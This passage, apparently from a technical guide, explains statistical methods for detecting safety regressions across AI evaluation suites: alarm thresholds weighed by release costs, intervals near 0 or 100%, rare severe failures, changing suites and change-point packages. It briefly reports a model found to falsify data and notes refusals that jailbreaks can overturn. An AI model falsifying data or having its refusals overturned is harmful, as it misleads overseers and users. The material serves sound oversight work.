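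After an alarm, the developer should report the date, the affected evaluations and the uncertainty in both. For the 6-point falls, the date would be almost certain after eight runs, and the 95% interval for each fall would run from about 4 to 8 points. The estimated falls may be slightly too large, because the developer chose the two evaluations for their large falls.

The 2-point fall has to be reported less precisely. If all dates were equally likely beforehand and the scores matched their averages exactly, the true date would have a probability of only 50%, and the five dates centred on it would have a combined probability of 90%. The 95% interval for the average fall would run from 1 to 3 points. On average, fewer than three of the 20 evaluations would pass the 3.29 threshold individually. Listing only those would wrongly suggest that the rest were unaffected, so the report should describe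 a decline across the suite and give an interval for every evaluation.

### What a missed regression costs

A 1% false-alarm rate is a convention that may not suit a release decision. If releasing a worse model does R times as much harm as needlessly delaying a good one, the developer should delay whenever the probability of a regression exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + R). This threshold is about 9% when R is 10 and about 1% when R is 100.

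For the standardized sum, the same rule gives a threshold. Let μ be the average z-score that the regression would produce. Then

threshold = μ/2 + ln(prior odds against a regression ÷ R) ÷ μ

Suppose one update in ten lowers scores across the suite by 2 points and the rest change nothing, so the odds against a regression are 9 to 1. With correlated errors, μ is 1.6 after one run and 3.8 after eight.

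| R | Threshold, eight runs | False alarms | Missed | Threshold, one run | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.47 | 0.7% | 10% | 2.18 | 1.5% | 73% |
| 10 | 1.85 | 3% | 3% | 0.72 | 23% | 20% |
| 100 | 1.24 | 11% | 0.6% | −0.73 | 77% | 1% |

On these assumptions, a developer who uses the conventional threshold of 2.33 after eight runs is acting as if a missed regression were only 1.7 times as bad as a delay. That ratio seems far too low for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

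With R at 100 and only one run, the developer would have to delay 77% of harmless updates, as the bottom right of the table shows. It would be better to respond to an alarm after the first run with seven more runs, or 28,000 answers. The developer could then apply the stricter threshold to all eight runs and delay the release beyond the extra week of testing only if they also raised an alarm.

R can also differ between evaluations. A fall in refusals of biological-weapons requests is probably worse than an equal fall in answers to harmless questions, so the developer can set a lower threshold for it. The probabilities and costs will be rough guesses, but writing them down before the results arrive prevents anyone from adjusting them to justify a release.

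### Scores near 0 or 100%

The example assumes a score of 90%, where the binomial standard error is about 2 points. At 99% the standard error is only 0.7 points, so a 2-point fall is much stronger evidence of a shift. A standard way to account for this is to replace each rate p with arcsin(√p), whose standard error is close to 1 ÷ (2√m) for m items whatever the rate. For one 200-item run against a well-established baseline, a fall from 90% to 88% then gives a z-score of 0.9, and a fall from 99% to 97% gives 2.1.

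The transformation works poorly when an evaluation has few failures. If a model gives 200 safe answers out of 200, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, and any later failure would have an infinite z-score. *evalci* includes the Wilson and exact Clopper–Pearson intervals, which avoid this problem. For 200 out of 200, the lower limit of the 95% interval is about 98% with either method.

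Exact counts also work for comparing runs. Suppose an evaluation had no failures in its 16 earlier runs, or 3,200 answers, and the first run of the updated model has two failures. If the model had not changed, the chance that both failures would fall among the last 200 of the 3,400 answers is 0.34%. The chance would be 5.9% for a single failure and 0.02% for three. As with McNemar's test, failures on paraphrases of one request should count only once.

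A score at its limit can also hide a change completely. If a model already fails an evaluation every time, its score can't get worse, and a perfect score doesn't show whether the model has moved closer to failing. For example, an update could make refusals much easier to overturn while the model still refuses every plainly worded request. A new series with harder items or jailbreak attempts could reveal such a change.

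### Rare but severe failures

Many runs will contain no example of a rare failure. Apollo Research found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data at a rate of 17 in 10,000. At that failure rate, 71% of runs of a 200-item evaluation would contain no failures.

When n independent answers contain no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For eight runs of one evaluation with no failures in 1,600 answers, that limit is 0.19%. At that rate, a service that received a million similar requests a day would produce about 1,900 daily failures. If the runs repeat the same 200 items, the limit applies only to those items, so a search for rare failures needs new and varied ones.

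A severe failure also counts no more in the average than a mild one. For the worst outcomes, such as usable instructions for a weapon, one confirmed case should start an investigation whatever the z-score. A person has to confirm it, because a judge model that wrongly flags one answer in a thousand would raise about four false alarms per run of this 4,000-item suite.

### When the suite changes or the record is short

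Replacing an evaluation can look like a regression. If the developer replaces an evaluation the model scores 90% on with one it scores 60% on, the suite's average falls by 1.5 points. With independent errors, that drop gives a z-score of about 3 after one run, even though the model hasn't changed.

The remedy is to compare each evaluation only with its own past and combine only evaluations with runs on both sides of the candidate date. A new evaluation should get less weight until it has a longer record. With four runs before an update and eight after, a 2-point fall gives an average z-score of 1.5 instead of 2.2. A developer that has kept the old model can fill in the missing history by running the new evaluation on it.

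Evaluations that models always pass are worth keeping, at least as a small sample, for the same reason as items that rarely flip. Retiring an evaluation because its latest score looks bad removes the evidence of a regression. The simulated suites should have the same gaps as the real record.

Frequent updates cause a similar problem, because each update that changes the scores starts a new baseline. After an alarm, gridcp discards all earlier data. With only four runs before an update and eight after, the correlated sum for the 2-point fall drops from 3.8 to 2.7. If the developer must also estimate the noise from those four runs, the threshold rises from 2.33 to 4.5, and the developer would probably miss the fall. Noise estimates from earlier, stable periods help if the evaluations and judges have not changed.

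### Open-source packages

Several packages cover parts of this procedure, but most of them assume normally distributed scores, independent errors, or both.

*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes R and Python versions of a fast online detector. The detector can model binomial data with the same number of items in every series, but it assumes the series are independent. Its search is exact for up to about five series and approximate for more. According to Moen and colleagues, the package has no tools for setting the threshold.

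The Python package *skchange* (Tveten, Kolstø and Moen, 2026) provides ESAC and SUBSET, along with tools that set thresholds by shuffling or resampling the data. It can also identify which series an unusual period affects, using a method that assumes the series are independent. Its developers are redesigning the interface, and code written for the old one will stop working in version 0.17.0.

The R package *ecp* (2013) searches for any change in the joint distribution of several series. This includes changes in noise, so a less consistent judge model could trigger it even if the average scores stayed the same. The R package *ocd* implements the methods of Chen and colleagues and assumes that the series are independent and normally distributed. Chen and colleagues suggest first using a change-free sample to remove the correlation between series.

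| Package | Language | Accepts yes-or-no results | Allows correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| gridcp | Python | One series at a time | Yes, for normally distributed scores |
| focus and focus-cpt | R and Python | Yes | No |
| skchange | Python | No binomial method described | Not when identifying the affected series |
| ocd | R | No | Only after removing the correlation |
| ecp | R | No specific model needed | Yes |
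| BayesChange | R | No | Yes, if all series break together |
| BASIC | Code from its authors | Yes | No |

None of these combines binomial counts, correlated errors and breaks in an unknown subset of the series. The closest option is probably to add a custom test to gridcp. The package accepts any test that it can calculate quickly from running totals, and a binomial comparison needs only the number of safe answers before and after each date. The developer could then set the threshold using simulated suites that include the shared judge error.

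To save time on long records, gridcp checks only some of the possible dates for a change, with wider gaps between them further back. A suite with a few dozen runs doesn't need this shortcut, so after an alarm the developer should test every date. The calculations take very little computing time, and nearly all the cost of a more sensitive suite comes from running the models.
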